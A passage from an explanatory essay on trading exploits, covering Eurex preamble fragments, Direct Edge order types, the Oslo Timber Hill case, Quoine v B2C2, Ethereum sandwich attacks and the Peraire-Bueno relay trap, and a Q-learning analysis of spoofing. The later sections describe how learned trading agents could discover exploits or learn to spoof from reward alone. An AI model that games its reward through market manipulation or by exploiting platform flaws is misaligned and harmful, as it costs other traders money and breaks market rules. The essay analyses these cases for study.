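No court has ruled on whether anyone sent the fragments or whether doing so was permissible. Mosaic asked the authority that supervises exchanges in the state of Hesse to intervene, and went to court when the authority did not. In December 2024 the administrative court in Wiesbaden decided that Mosaic lacked standing, because German law has the supervisor act "solely in the public interest" and not on behalf of an individual firm. On 11 February 2025 Mosaic complained to the EU regulator ESMA, which acknowledged the complaint but declined to comment on it to Global Trading.

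### From frames to packets

On 8 December 2025 Eurex announced that its frame limit would become a packet limit from 20 April 2026 (Eurex, 2025). The thresholds stayed at 30,000 a second and 600,000 a minute, but they now cover every signal that marks the start of a packet, whether or not a complete packet follows. A firm sending three million fragments a second would use up its per-second allowance in a hundredth of a second. Eurex also forbade sending packets in any way intended to bypass the limits.

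In the same announcement, Eurex confirmed part of Mosaic's account. It wrote that, until the change, it had permitted firms to send custom signal patterns to reduce latency, provided these did not disrupt its systems or break other rules, and that it had set no specific limit on them. The counting rule therefore did have a gap, and Eurex knew that firms could gain speed from such patterns. Eurex did not disclose which firms had used them, how often, or what they had earned. Because it described the patterns as permitted, the announcement is not an admission that anyone broke its rules.

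Traders told Global Trading that the change amounts to a ban. A Eurex spokesman said that it prohibits nothing and only clarifies how the exchange enforces its existing limits. In practice it seems closer to a ban, because a tactic that needs millions of attempts a second is of little use at 30,000. The traders also expected the exchange's reaction-time data to show whether the practice had stopped after 20 April. Negative reaction times should have become much rarer from that date if Mosaic was right, but not if they came from noise and cable lengths. No such comparison appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the new limit worked.

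Other exchanges have been stricter. According to Celent, CME and Cboe had already introduced rules against deliberately corrupted or partial messages. In early 2026 Global Trading reported that the New York Stock Exchange was taking a tougher line than Eurex, and that Hong Kong's exchange and Cboe had also clarified that they ban the practice.

By late March the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, had suspended the Cboe rule. *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe’s New Disruptive Trading Rule*, by the law firm Katten, explains that Cboe had used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial rules, on the grounds that it was only writing down an existing prohibition. In Katten's view, the rule placed many new obligations on traders without public comment. Cboe and Eurex both presented their changes as clarifications, but Cboe implied that the conduct had always been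 forbidden, while Eurex implied that it had been allowed.

Another possible remedy is to add randomness. Deutsche Börse explains that speculative triggering is profitable because the network is so predictable that the first byte in reliably wins. Stephane Tyc, whose company McKay Brothers sells fast connections to traders, told Global Trading that some exchanges have deliberately added randomness so that traders can't exploit this kind of predictability. A random delay of, say, up to 50 nanoseconds would make a lead of 3.2 nanoseconds nearly worthless. But it would also make larger, more ordinary speed advantages less reliable, which the firms that paid for them would probably resent.

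### A hidden order at the front of the queue

The Direct Edge case is about the order book itself. American rules generally prevent an exchange from displaying a bid as high as an offer already displayed at another exchange. If a trader sends such a bid and doesn't want it passed on to the other exchange, the exchange that receives it can display it at a lower price that is allowed, which is called price sliding, or accept it at its full price and hide it.

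A simplified example with invented prices shows why the choice matters. The highest bid anywhere is $10.00, and the lowest offer is $10.01, on a different exchange. Two traders each want to buy 500 shares at $10.01.

1. At 10:00:01 Ann sends an ordinary order. The exchange can't display it at $10.01, so it re-prices the order to $10.00 and ranks it there.
2. At 10:00:04 Ben sends a Hide Not Slide order. The exchange keeps it at $10.01, out of sight.
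3. At 10:00:06 somebody buys the last shares on offer at $10.01 on the other exchange. The lowest offer is now $10.02, so a bid of $10.01 has become legal to display. Ben's order appears at that price immediately. The exchange moves Ann's order back up to $10.01, but the change of price gives it a new time, and it joins the queue behind Ben's.
4. At 10:00:07 a seller offers 500 shares at $10.01. Ben buys all of them.

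Ann was willing to pay the same price and placed her order three seconds earlier, but she gets no shares. If she still wants them immediately, she has to pay $10.02 a share, $5 more in total. Ben has bought half a cent below the new midpoint of $10.015, a gain of $2.50 on paper. If a seller had arrived between the second and third steps, Ben would also have traded first, because his hidden bid was a cent higher than Ann's displayed one. The sums are small, but a high-frequency firm may be in Ben's position thousands of times a day.

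Ben's priority is logical, because his order was waiting at $10.01 while Ann's was waiting at $10.00. But Ann may not have known she had a choice.

### What the SEC found

Haim Bodek, who ran the high-frequency trading firm Trading Machines, complained to the SEC about order types like these. He argued that his firm had not known how these orders worked and had lost money to competitors who did. The SEC's announcement of the case does not mention him.

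In January 2015 the SEC (2015) announced a settlement with EDGA and EDGX, the two exchanges that Direct Edge had owned. From 2010 until late 2014 their rules described a single price-sliding process, but the exchanges offered three order types, called Hide Not Slide, Price Adjust and Single Re-Price. The rules did not fully and accurately describe the prices at which the exchanges would rank these orders, or describe which of the three types had priority over the others.

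Direct Edge developed Hide Not Slide after a trading firm asked for it, and consulted certain high-frequency firms about how it should operate. It gave only some members complete and accurate information about it. The technical specifications sent to all members contained inaccuracies, so a member without that information could still have been misled after carefully reading both the rules and the specifications.

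National Law Review's *SEC Sanctions Two Exchanges for Failing to Accurately Describe Order Types* (2015) adds that the exchanges changed which order type applied by default and told only the preferred members. This may have mattered more to ordinary users. A trader in Ann's position could have sent the same instruction on two days and received different treatment. The article also reports that trading firms had requested two of the order types, whereas the SEC's announcement mentions only Hide Not Slide.

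EDGA and EDGX agreed to pay $14 million, the SEC's largest penalty against a national securities exchange at that time, without admitting or denying the findings. They also agreed to have their chief executives certify for three years that the rules described every order type accurately and completely. The exchanges themselves committed the violations by operating differently from the rules they had filed. This settlement imposed no penalty on the firms that used Hide Not Slide, and the SEC's announcement contains no estimate of what those firms gained.

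### Was Hide Not Slide an exploit?

Hide Not Slide is hard to call an exploit, because an exploit has to benefit its user in a way the designers did not intend. Direct Edge built the order type at a customer's request, asked likely users how it should work, and ran it as planned, so a firm that used it to get ahead of Ann was using it as intended.

There are two ways to argue the opposite. One is that the SEC was also a designer, alongside Direct Edge. American exchanges need the SEC's approval for rules on order types, and the SEC had approved a single sliding process, so the priority given to Hide Not Slide orders was not part of the design it had accepted. The other is that the quirk was in the other traders, who relied on an inaccurate rulebook. Some of the profit probably depended on their ignorance, because Ann would have chosen the same order type if she had known about it, and would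 then have been ahead of Ben.

The exchanges kept Hide Not Slide and corrected their rules in late 2014, with the SEC's approval. If the order type had been a defect, the obvious repair would have been to remove it. Accurate rules remove the profit that came from other traders' ignorance but leave the profit that comes from choosing a suitable order type. It is therefore more accurate to call Hide Not Slide an undisclosed privilege that was also partly an exploit while other traders didn't know about it.

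Eurex's fragments fit the definition better, though not perfectly. Nobody designed the switches to reward half-formed orders, and Deutsche Börse refers to speculative triggering as a problem. The frame limit counted complete frames, which suited its stated purpose of keeping the network stable, and Eurex says the fragments never reached the trading system. But the limit also restricted how many chances a firm had to be early, and for that purpose Eurex needed to count every frame a firm started, including those it never completed. The advantage may have begun as an accident, but by 2025 Eurex knew about custom patterns and permitted them as a matter of policy, which weakens the case for calling the tactic an exploit.

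A learned agent of the usual kind probably would not have discovered the fragments. Its list of actions might include buying, selling and cancelling, but not sending half a preamble, which takes an engineer with control over the network hardware. If a firm gave a program that control and penalised it whenever the exchange's counter went over 30,000, sending fragments would bring in profit without incurring the penalty.

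Hide Not Slide is a much more plausible discovery for a learned agent, because an order type is just another action it can choose. An agent trained on the live exchange with access to all three sliding orders could find that one was filled sooner and use it more, without knowing the written rules. The inaccurate rulebook would therefore have hindered it less than it hindered human readers. However, a simulator built from the filed rules would have contained only one kind of sliding order.

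## Profiting from faulty platforms and predictable programs

Direct Edge's order types worked as designed, but traders have also profited from software that worked badly, including a market-making program in Oslo with a careless pricing rule, a crypto exchange in Singapore that lost its main source of quotes, and a relay on the Ethereum network that released information too early. All three cases went to court, which left unusually good evidence of who found each weakness and what they knew at the time.

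### Timber Hill and the two day traders

Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers, used a program to make markets in shares on the Oslo exchange. Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the case, describes the program's weakness. After each trade in certain rarely traded shares, it moved both its bid and its ask, regardless of how many shares had changed hands.

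Two day traders independently noticed this while watching orders and trades, and guessed they were dealing with a computer. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

An example with invented prices shows how they used it. Suppose the program raises both its quotes by half a krone whenever someone buys, and lowers them by the same amount whenever someone sells.

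| Trader's order | Program's bid afterwards | Program's ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 99.00 | 100.00 |
| Buy 1,000 at 100.00 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| Buy 10 at 100.50 | 100.00 | 101.00 |
| Buy 10 at 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |
| Buy 10 at 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Buy 10 at 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Sell 1,000 at 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Sell 40 at 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |

The first purchase is large because the price has not yet moved. The trader makes the four small ones only to push up the program's bid. He pays 104,050 kroner for 1,040 shares and sells them for 105,540, a profit of 1,490 kroner before brokerage fees. The two men also ran the sequence in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

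The trick would have failed if the program had taken trade size into account. If it had moved its quotes by half a krone for every thousand shares traded, four purchases of ten shares would have raised the bid by only 0.02 kroner, to 99.52, and the trader would have sold at a loss.

The exploit also needed a quiet market, because an order from anyone else could break the pattern. The traders therefore usually finished within a few minutes, and they still sometimes lost money. The charges covered sequences traded between November 2007 and March 2008. One man made 243,000 kroner from 42 of them and the other made 156,442 from 30, so each averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner a sequence before fees. On 14 March 2008 the price of one of the shares, Odfjell B, swung so much that the exchange halted trading in it.

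In October 2010 the Oslo district court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

### Why the Supreme Court acquitted them

In *Robotsaken*, Knudsen (2012), who prosecuted the case, emphasised that all five judges found that the trades fell within the wording of Norway's ban on manipulation. Unlike ordinary speculators, who hope the price will move, the two traders bought shares in order to move it, and their small purchases suggested a demand that didn't exist. The judges also considered the prices artificial, because they came from the program's automatic response rather than from supply and demand. It didn't help the defence that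 the prices lasted only minutes. In 2011, in a case where a trader had held a price down for one second, the EU's Court of Justice had held that an artificial price needn't last any particular time.

The majority acquitted the men anyway. Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that fits the wording of a statute but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Justice Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, applied it with some doubt, since the men had clearly intended to move the price and had no respectable reason for doing so. But two court-appointed experts and several market participants regarded the tactic as generally accepted. The men had traded openly and given no false information, and they were small traders who could do little harm to the wider market. Because they usually bought only part of what the program offered, other traders had little reason to think the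 shares were underpriced.

Webster also counted in their favour that Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its prices in this irrational way, which removed an inefficiency from the market. A firm may reasonably decide that an imperfect program is cheaper than a perfect one, even if other traders sometimes profit from its flaws. She was therefore reluctant to make it a crime for those traders to adapt to how the program behaves.

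Justice Tønder, joined by one colleague, would have convicted the men. He saw no legitimate purpose in creating a false price solely to profit from it. They could have told the regulator if they had wanted to expose a flaw, but they used it for months. He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad human trader, who would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas a program carries on until the people responsible for it notice. Every further sequence puts more false prices into the market. There was some evidence that this affected others. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times about swings in one of the shares, which had affected the bank's derivatives.

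Tønder's argument about harm seems stronger than the majority's. The majority has the better argument on deception, because the profit didn't depend on anyone believing something false. The program raised its prices after any purchase, whatever the buyer's reasons. Knudsen asks in the slides whether traders were now free to manipulate a market whenever a robot was on the other side. Knudsen doesn't answer yes, and notes that the majority had been in doubt and that a new EU regulation was on its way.

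Larsen later made a profit in a simpler way. According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing*, he told the Financial Times that he had bought shares cheaply because the bank UBS forgot to set a lower limit on one of its programs. UBS phoned to ask him to reverse the trade, and he refused. That profit came almost entirely from UBS's error. Profiting from Timber Hill's program also took skill, because the traders had to infer a hidden rule from its quotes and devise a sequence of orders that exploited the rule.

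A learned agent might find the Timber Hill exploit quite easily. The exploit takes only ordinary purchases and sales, and the simple reward described earlier, the change in the agent's wealth at the midpoint price, would encourage it at almost every step, so the agent wouldn't have to complete the whole sequence by luck before receiving any reward. In the example, the first large purchase gives a reward of zero. Each small purchase then raises the midpoint by half a krone, which is worth about 500 kroner to an agent holding a thousand shares. The four small purchases earn a total reward of 2,030 kroner, and the final sales reduce that by only 540. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but both of the traders who used the exploit were human.

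### A fallback price in Singapore

In Singapore, nobody went looking for a weakness. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange there, and B2C2, an English company, was one of its market makers. On 19 April 2017 B2C2's program sold ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, for about 10 bitcoin each when the market rate was about 0.04. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes the chain of failures behind these trades:

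1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary change to its own market-making program. That program copied prices from other exchanges and accounted for about 98% of the platform's market-making trades. Without those prices, it stopped placing new orders to exchange ether and bitcoin.
2. The existing orders gradually ran out, and by 19 April the order book was nearly empty.
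3. Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform constantly estimated what it would cost them to buy the ether back from sellers in the book, and the estimate shot up.
4. The platform concluded that they might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, however high that was.
5. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders in the book. It found too few, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether.
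6. When the cheaper offers were gone, B2C2's offers became the best available. The platform bought from B2C2 in 13 trades.

An invented example shows how the estimate in the third step could go so wrong. Suppose a customer owes 100 ether, which would normally cost 4 bitcoin. If the order book has only 60 ether on offer at 0.04 bitcoin each and the next 40 cost 0.5 bitcoin each, the platform's estimate of the cost to repay the debt rises to 22.4 bitcoin, although ether costs no more than before on other exchanges.

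B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092.5 bitcoin. The buyers didn't have that much, so their balances went negative. The next day, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, Quoine's chief technology officer decided to cancel the trades and reverse the payments. B2C2 sued.

The fallback price existed because B2C2's program couldn't run without a starting price. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of the program, first set it to a very high number, then to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He knew that the program would offer ether at this price if the order book emptied. But the trial judge accepted that Boonen hadn't seen a sale at that price as a real possibility and hadn't known about Quoine's fault. The judge considered the programming opportunistic, because it put B2C2 in the best position to profit from an unlikely event, but not sinister.

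The profit therefore came from an error. B2C2's program followed an instruction that Boonen had written for an empty order book. It didn't search for anything or detect that the platform was failing.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's agreement with its users stated that a filled order was irreversible, and the courts found no other term that let Quoine cancel the trades. Its main remaining argument was unilateral mistake, under which a court may undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. But programs had made these contracts without direct human involvement, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

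The trial judge looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the buyers and the seller meeting on the floor of an exchange on 19 April, where B2C2 would almost certainly have noticed the mistake. The judge considered this comparison artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade through programs.

On appeal, four of the five judges still focused on what the programmer knew, but they included anything he learned up to the moment of the trade. A programmer who learns of a fault and leaves the program running therefore can't rely on his ignorance when he wrote it. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They found that Boonen had neither that knowledge nor that aim. They also held that the buyers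 were mistaken about how the platform would behave rather than about a term of the contracts.

In February 2020 the court therefore confirmed that Quoine had broken its contract, but it overturned a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The amount of damages was to be decided in separate proceedings. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, which had become much more valuable since the trades.

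The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Anyone who saw ether selling at 250 times the market price would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Mance did not think B2C2 should keep the proceeds just because its programmer hadn't foreseen the situation.

The majority's test can favour a programmer who gives little thought to unusual situations. Mance's test avoids this problem but makes trades less certain, because traders would have to guess how strange a price must be before a court will undo the sale.

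It is also unclear how the majority's test would apply to a learned agent. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A trained neural network can also be deterministic, but no programmer chose its responses. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so it made sense to ask what he was thinking when he did.

Such an agent could also learn to deliberately place the kind of offer that B2C2's program placed by default. An offer to sell at 250 times the market price usually costs almost nothing to leave in the book, and it makes a very large profit if the book empties of other offers. The agent might learn to keep such an offer in place, but only if its simulator occasionally had outages that emptied the book.

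### Trading ahead of pending transactions

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. New transactions generally wait in public view until one of these computers, called a validator, adds a batch of them to the ledger as a block. Whoever assembles the block can see the transactions beforehand and profit by choosing their order (Torpey, 2026, *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*). This profit is usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

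Front-running means trading ahead of an order that one knows is coming. On a stock exchange, a dishonest broker could do it with a client's order. On Ethereum, anyone can read the pending transactions, and trading bots do so constantly. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), which largely started the research literature on these bots, documented how bots that had spotted the same opportunity outbid one another on transaction fees to secure an earlier place in the block. The competition resembled the race for stale quotes, except that the bots competed on fees as well as speed.

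The most notorious kind of front-running is the sandwich attack, in which a bot buys just before a customer's purchase and sells just after it. It often takes place in a pool, a program that holds two currencies and sets the price by a formula. A common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and $2 million in a dollar-linked currency, and a customer wants to spend $100,000 on ether. After the purchase the pool would hold $2.1 million, so it would have to hold 952.4 ether, and the customer would receive the other 47.6.

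A bot sees the order and spends $100,000 first, getting the 47.6 ether. The customer's $100,000 now buys only 43.3. The bot then sells its ether back to the pool for about $109,500, a gain of $9,500 before fees. Customers can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept, so the attack works only if that minimum is low enough.

The pool is as predictable as Timber Hill's program, but its formula takes the size of each trade into account. If the bot bought ether and sold it back with nobody trading in between, it would recover only its $100,000. To profit, it needs a customer's order that it can detect in advance.

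Some bots copy profitable trades without analyzing why they are profitable. Such a bot takes a pending transaction, replaces the sender's address with its own, and tests the result on a private copy of the ledger. If the test leaves the bot richer, it submits the copy with a higher fee so that the copy goes through first. In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020) describe trying to rescue tokens worth about $12,000 that somebody had sent to the wrong address, where anyone who knew the right command could collect them. They tried to disguise the command, but a bot copied it and took the tokens.

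Copying bots are perhaps the closest thing in live markets to programs that find exploits by themselves. But people wrote them, they don't learn from one attempt to the next, and they can act only after someone else submits a profitable transaction. Unlike a program trading on a stock exchange, they can do a test run with exactly the code that will decide the real outcome, because the ledger and the programs on it are public.

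A bot's test run can still be misleading if the surrounding transactions change before the block is final, or if somebody has set a trap. Torpey reports that in June 2026 someone trapped Jaredfromsubway, a bot notorious for sandwich attacks, and took about $7.5 million.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who both studied at MIT, set a larger trap in April 2023 that exploited the way most validators get their blocks. These validators use MEV-Boost, a program that the developer group Flashbots introduced in 2022, to get finished blocks from specialised builders rather than ordering the transactions themselves. A relay passes the blocks on. It first shows the validator only a header, which summarises the block, and is supposed to release the contents only after the validator has committed to the block by signing the header. A validator that saw the contents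 sooner could read the bots' trades and rearrange them.

The following account combines DL News' *Court dispatch*, which draws on the indictment, and Chowdhary's *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (2026), which draws on the judge's opinion.

1. The brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited for the network to select one of them to add a block.
2. They submitted eight bait transactions that looked like purchases of rarely traded currencies. Bots belonging to three traders bought the same currencies first, expecting to resell them at a profit once the bait purchases had gone through.
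3. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, called Ultrasound, didn't check those fields and released the contents of the block.
4. The brothers replaced their purchases with sales. The bots' money went to the brothers, and the bots were left holding currencies that they couldn't resell.

The brothers made about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds. In one example from the trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

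Prosecutors said that the brothers had planned this for months, so people searched for the exploit, as they did in Oslo. The profit came from skill combined with two weaknesses in other people's software. The bots responded predictably to a certain kind of pending order, and the relay had a bug. The brothers needed both weaknesses, because the bots would probably have made an ordinary profit from the bait if the relay had worked correctly, and the block would have contained little worth taking without the bots.

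### From indictment to acquittal

In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences. The defence emphasised the alleged victims' own business. The *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) describes the alleged victims' bots as programmed to carry out sandwich trades. The jury could not agree on a verdict at a trial in late 2025, and the brothers asked the judge, Jessica Clarke, to acquit them.

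Both sides argued their cases at a hearing in early 2026, which DL News covered. The prosecution said nearly every step had been a trick. The bots' owners had testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen. MEV-Boost was designed, according to its specifications, to stop validators from modifying blocks, and Flashbots had fixed the bug within 24 hours.

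The defence replied that a pending transaction comes with no guarantee about which transactions will come before or after it, and that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service to break. Clarke asked whether the network's automatic penalty, which the brothers had incurred for the invalid signature, worked like a rule, and their lawyer said it was only a disincentive. He also cited the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 had exploited the design of a crypto lending service, Mango Markets, to borrow millions against nearly worthless collateral. A judge had acquitted Eisenberg of fraud, partly because the service had no terms that forbade what he did.

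Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it, and she found none in the bait transactions. The header contained false data, but Chowdhary quotes her finding that it "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked those fields. The bug that made the exploit possible therefore also protected the brothers from conviction, since false data that the relay had checked and accepted might well have been material.

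Clarke ordered the clerk to close the case, and there will be no retrial. The prosecution probably can't appeal, because in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on trying someone twice prevents appeals against acquittals of this kind after a hung jury.

Coin Center, a crypto policy group, had warned that a conviction would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators, and *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that crypto lawyers praised the decision. But the ruling is narrower than the slogan "code is law". Clarke decided only whether the trial evidence could support the charges, and expressly left open whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke some other law. She also relied on the fact that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's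 *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Larsen and Veiby, by contrast, traded on a regulated market under a law that banned misleading signals even without a false statement, and all five Norwegian judges found that their trades fell within its wording.

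## How a learning program comes to spoof

The bait in the Peraire-Bueno case worked because bots reacted to purchases that the brothers never meant to complete. Spoofing uses similar bait on an ordinary exchange, a large order that the trader means to cancel. People have spoofed real markets for years, but the evidence that a program can learn to do it without being told to comes from a mathematical model and a simulated market.

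### A false signal in the order book

Suppose a trader wants to sell 100 shares. Selling immediately means accepting the bid of $50.00. The trader would rather get the ask of $50.01, so they add their order to the sell orders waiting at that price. To attract buyers, they then place an order to buy 4,000 shares at $50.00.

| Side | Price | Shares before | Shares with the large order |
|---|---|---|---|
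| Sell | $50.02 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Sell | $50.01 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Buy | $50.00 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Buy | $49.99 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

1. The large order goes to the back of the queue at $50.00. Under price-time priority, it can't trade until somebody has sold 2,000 shares to the buyers ahead of it, so displaying it briefly carries little risk.
2. Other traders' programs now find three times as many shares wanted at the bid as offered at the ask. They predict a rise and buy at $50.01 while they still can.
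3. One of them buys the trader's 100 shares.
4. The trader cancels the order for 4,000.

The trader has made one dollar more than by selling at the bid, and can repeat the trick many times a day.

The other traders' mistake is understandable. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, explain that the market interprets one-sided pressure in the book as a change in how many investors want to buy or sell. That interpretation is often right. A common measure of the pressure is the volume imbalance,

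ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a),

where V_b is the number of shares at the best bid and V_a the number at the best ask. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.5. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, call a book buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. They examined Nasdaq data from April 2023. Orders to buy Cisco shares immediately arrived about every 10 seconds when the book was buy-heavy, every 40 seconds when it was neutral, and every two minutes when it was sell-heavy. A program that ignored the imbalance would be giving up useful information, and spoofers take advantage of programs that use it.

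### Spoofing as a ready-made choice

Earlier models of spoofing gave the agent spoofing as a ready-made action. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) describes a trader moving around a small grid, where each square represents a different holding of two futures contracts. A shortage of willing sellers blocks one square. The trader can buy or sell either contract honestly, buy or sell either one manipulatively, or do nothing. A manipulative purchase includes placing a large false sell order, cancelling it and buying at the lower price, all as a single action, and it moves the obstacle out of the way. An agent in this model can learn whether spoofing is profitable, but it doesn't need to learn how to do it.

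Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated market with many traders and wrote the spoofer's strategy by hand. In the model by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, an investor decides how heavily to spoof by weighing the gains against an expected fine. Cartea (2020) explained in an Oxford seminar that this investor spoofs less as the expected fine grows. Such models help researchers study incentives and harm, but they can't show whether a program would learn to spoof by itself.

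### How reward leads to the sequence

A learner can spoof if it has separate actions for placing orders on each side of the order book. Suppose an agent holds 100 Cisco shares and every half-second chooses either to offer them at the ask or to place a large buy order at the bid. Either order expires before the next choice.

The reward is again the change in wealth at the midpoint price. With a spread of one cent, selling 100 shares at the ask earns 50 cents. The large buy order earns nothing, because it joins the existing bid and leaves the midpoint where it was. The agent therefore has to connect a sale with the buy order it placed one step earlier, which is harder than learning to exploit Timber Hill's program, where each small purchase would have brought an immediate reward.

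Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, makes that connection by keeping a value for every action in every state. The value estimates all the reward that will follow. After each step the program updates it:

new value = old value + η × (reward + δ × best value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate η controls how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor δ makes later rewards count for less. The example uses η = 0.125 and δ = 0.95, as in the simulations by Cartea and colleagues. All values start at zero, and the agent begins by acting at random. The first two rows below show one attempt to sell 100 shares, and the last two show part of a later attempt. Values are in cents.

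| Book | Action | Result | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Large buy order | Book turns buy-heavy | 0 + 0.125 × (0 + 0.95 × 0 − 0) | 0 |
| Buy-heavy | Offer shares | Sold | 0 + 0.125 × (50 + 0 − 0) | 6.25 |
| Neutral | Large buy order | Book turns buy-heavy | 0 + 0.125 × (0 + 0.95 × 6.25 − 0) | 0.74 |
| Buy-heavy | Offer shares | Not sold, book returns to neutral | 6.25 + 0.125 × (0 + 0.95 × 0.74 − 6.25) | 5.56 |

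In the third row, the large buy order gains a positive value, although it has never earned anything directly, because it has led to a state in which the agent once made a sale.

Whether the agent ends up preferring this order depends on how much the tilt helps. In the Nasdaq data, an offer of Cisco shares at the ask had a 0.60% chance of trading within half a second in a neutral book and a 1.98% chance in a buy-heavy one. Suppose for simplicity that the large order never trades and that the book returns to neutral after every failed offer. An agent that always offers its shares can then expect V cents, where

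V = 0.0060 × 50 + 0.9940 × 0.95 × V,

which gives about 5.4. An agent that alternates between the large buy order and the offer can expect

V = 0.95 × (0.0198 × 50 + 0.9802 × 0.95 × V),

or about 8.2. With enough practice the agent will therefore learn to alternate. Neither action is spoofing by itself, and the program contains no concept of misleading anyone.

### Why the choice of algorithm matters little

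The two-action example leaves out the main danger to a spoofer, which is that somebody trades against the large order. Cartea and colleagues include it. Their learner is a market maker with seven permitted actions: a small buy or sell order at the best price, a large buy or sell order at the best price, an immediate purchase or sale, and doing nothing. It knows only its own holdings and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. Its reward at each step is

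change in wealth − α × q²,

where q is the number of units it holds after the step and α measures its dislike of holding them. The aim is to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. A sequence counts as spoofing if the maker places a large order on one side and, at the next step, an order on the other.

They worked out the best possible strategy mathematically rather than training a program and watching what it did, because the result of training might have depended on the program. In a problem of this kind, at least one optimal strategy is stationary, meaning it prescribes the same action whenever the same state recurs. Standard methods, including Q-learning, are designed to find such a strategy. If the optimal strategy contains a spoofing sequence, any algorithm that reaches it will spoof.

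The result doesn't cover an algorithm that settles on a strategy worse than the optimum. This matters because Q-learning has been proven to reach the optimum with a table of values like the one above, but generally not with the neural networks used in larger systems.

Whether the optimal strategy includes spoofing depends on α. Take a maker who holds shares. If α is very high, it sells them immediately at the bid. If α is very low, it is content to buy more. For some values in between, it does best to place a large buy order and then try to sell. Cartea and colleagues prove that such values exist if a large order can tilt the book and two conditions hold:

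- In a buy-heavy book, a sell order at the ask is more likely to trade than a buy order at the bid.
- In a sell-heavy book, the buy order is more likely to trade.

They also assume that each probability rises or falls steadily as the book tilts. The theorem doesn't give the width of the range of α, so we can't use it to estimate how many real firms would choose a value inside it. In the model, a maker that dislikes inventory enough never spoofs, and the range shrinks to nothing as the spread approaches zero, because waiting for a better price no longer gains anything.

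### What the Nasdaq data can support

Cartea and colleagues estimated the probabilities for six large American companies by adding imaginary one-unit orders to the back of the recorded queues and checking whether they would have traded. These are some of their results for orders that wait one second:

| Company | Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Sell | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
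| Apple | Buy | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Cisco | Sell | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Cisco | Buy | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Microsoft | Sell | 20.3% | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| Microsoft | Buy | 23.4% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

Both conditions held for all six companies, whether the maker acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. The assumption of steady change failed once, narrowly, for Tesla buy orders, which traded 26.61% of the time in a buy-heavy book and 26.60% in a neutral one.

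These figures describe how trading on a real exchange responded to the tilt of the book. They don't show that any program was spoofing on Nasdaq, or that a false tilt works as well as a genuine one. A book is often buy-heavy because many people want to buy, and some of them would have bought at the ask anyway. The model assumes that the maker's false order attracts as many buyers as a genuine tilt would.

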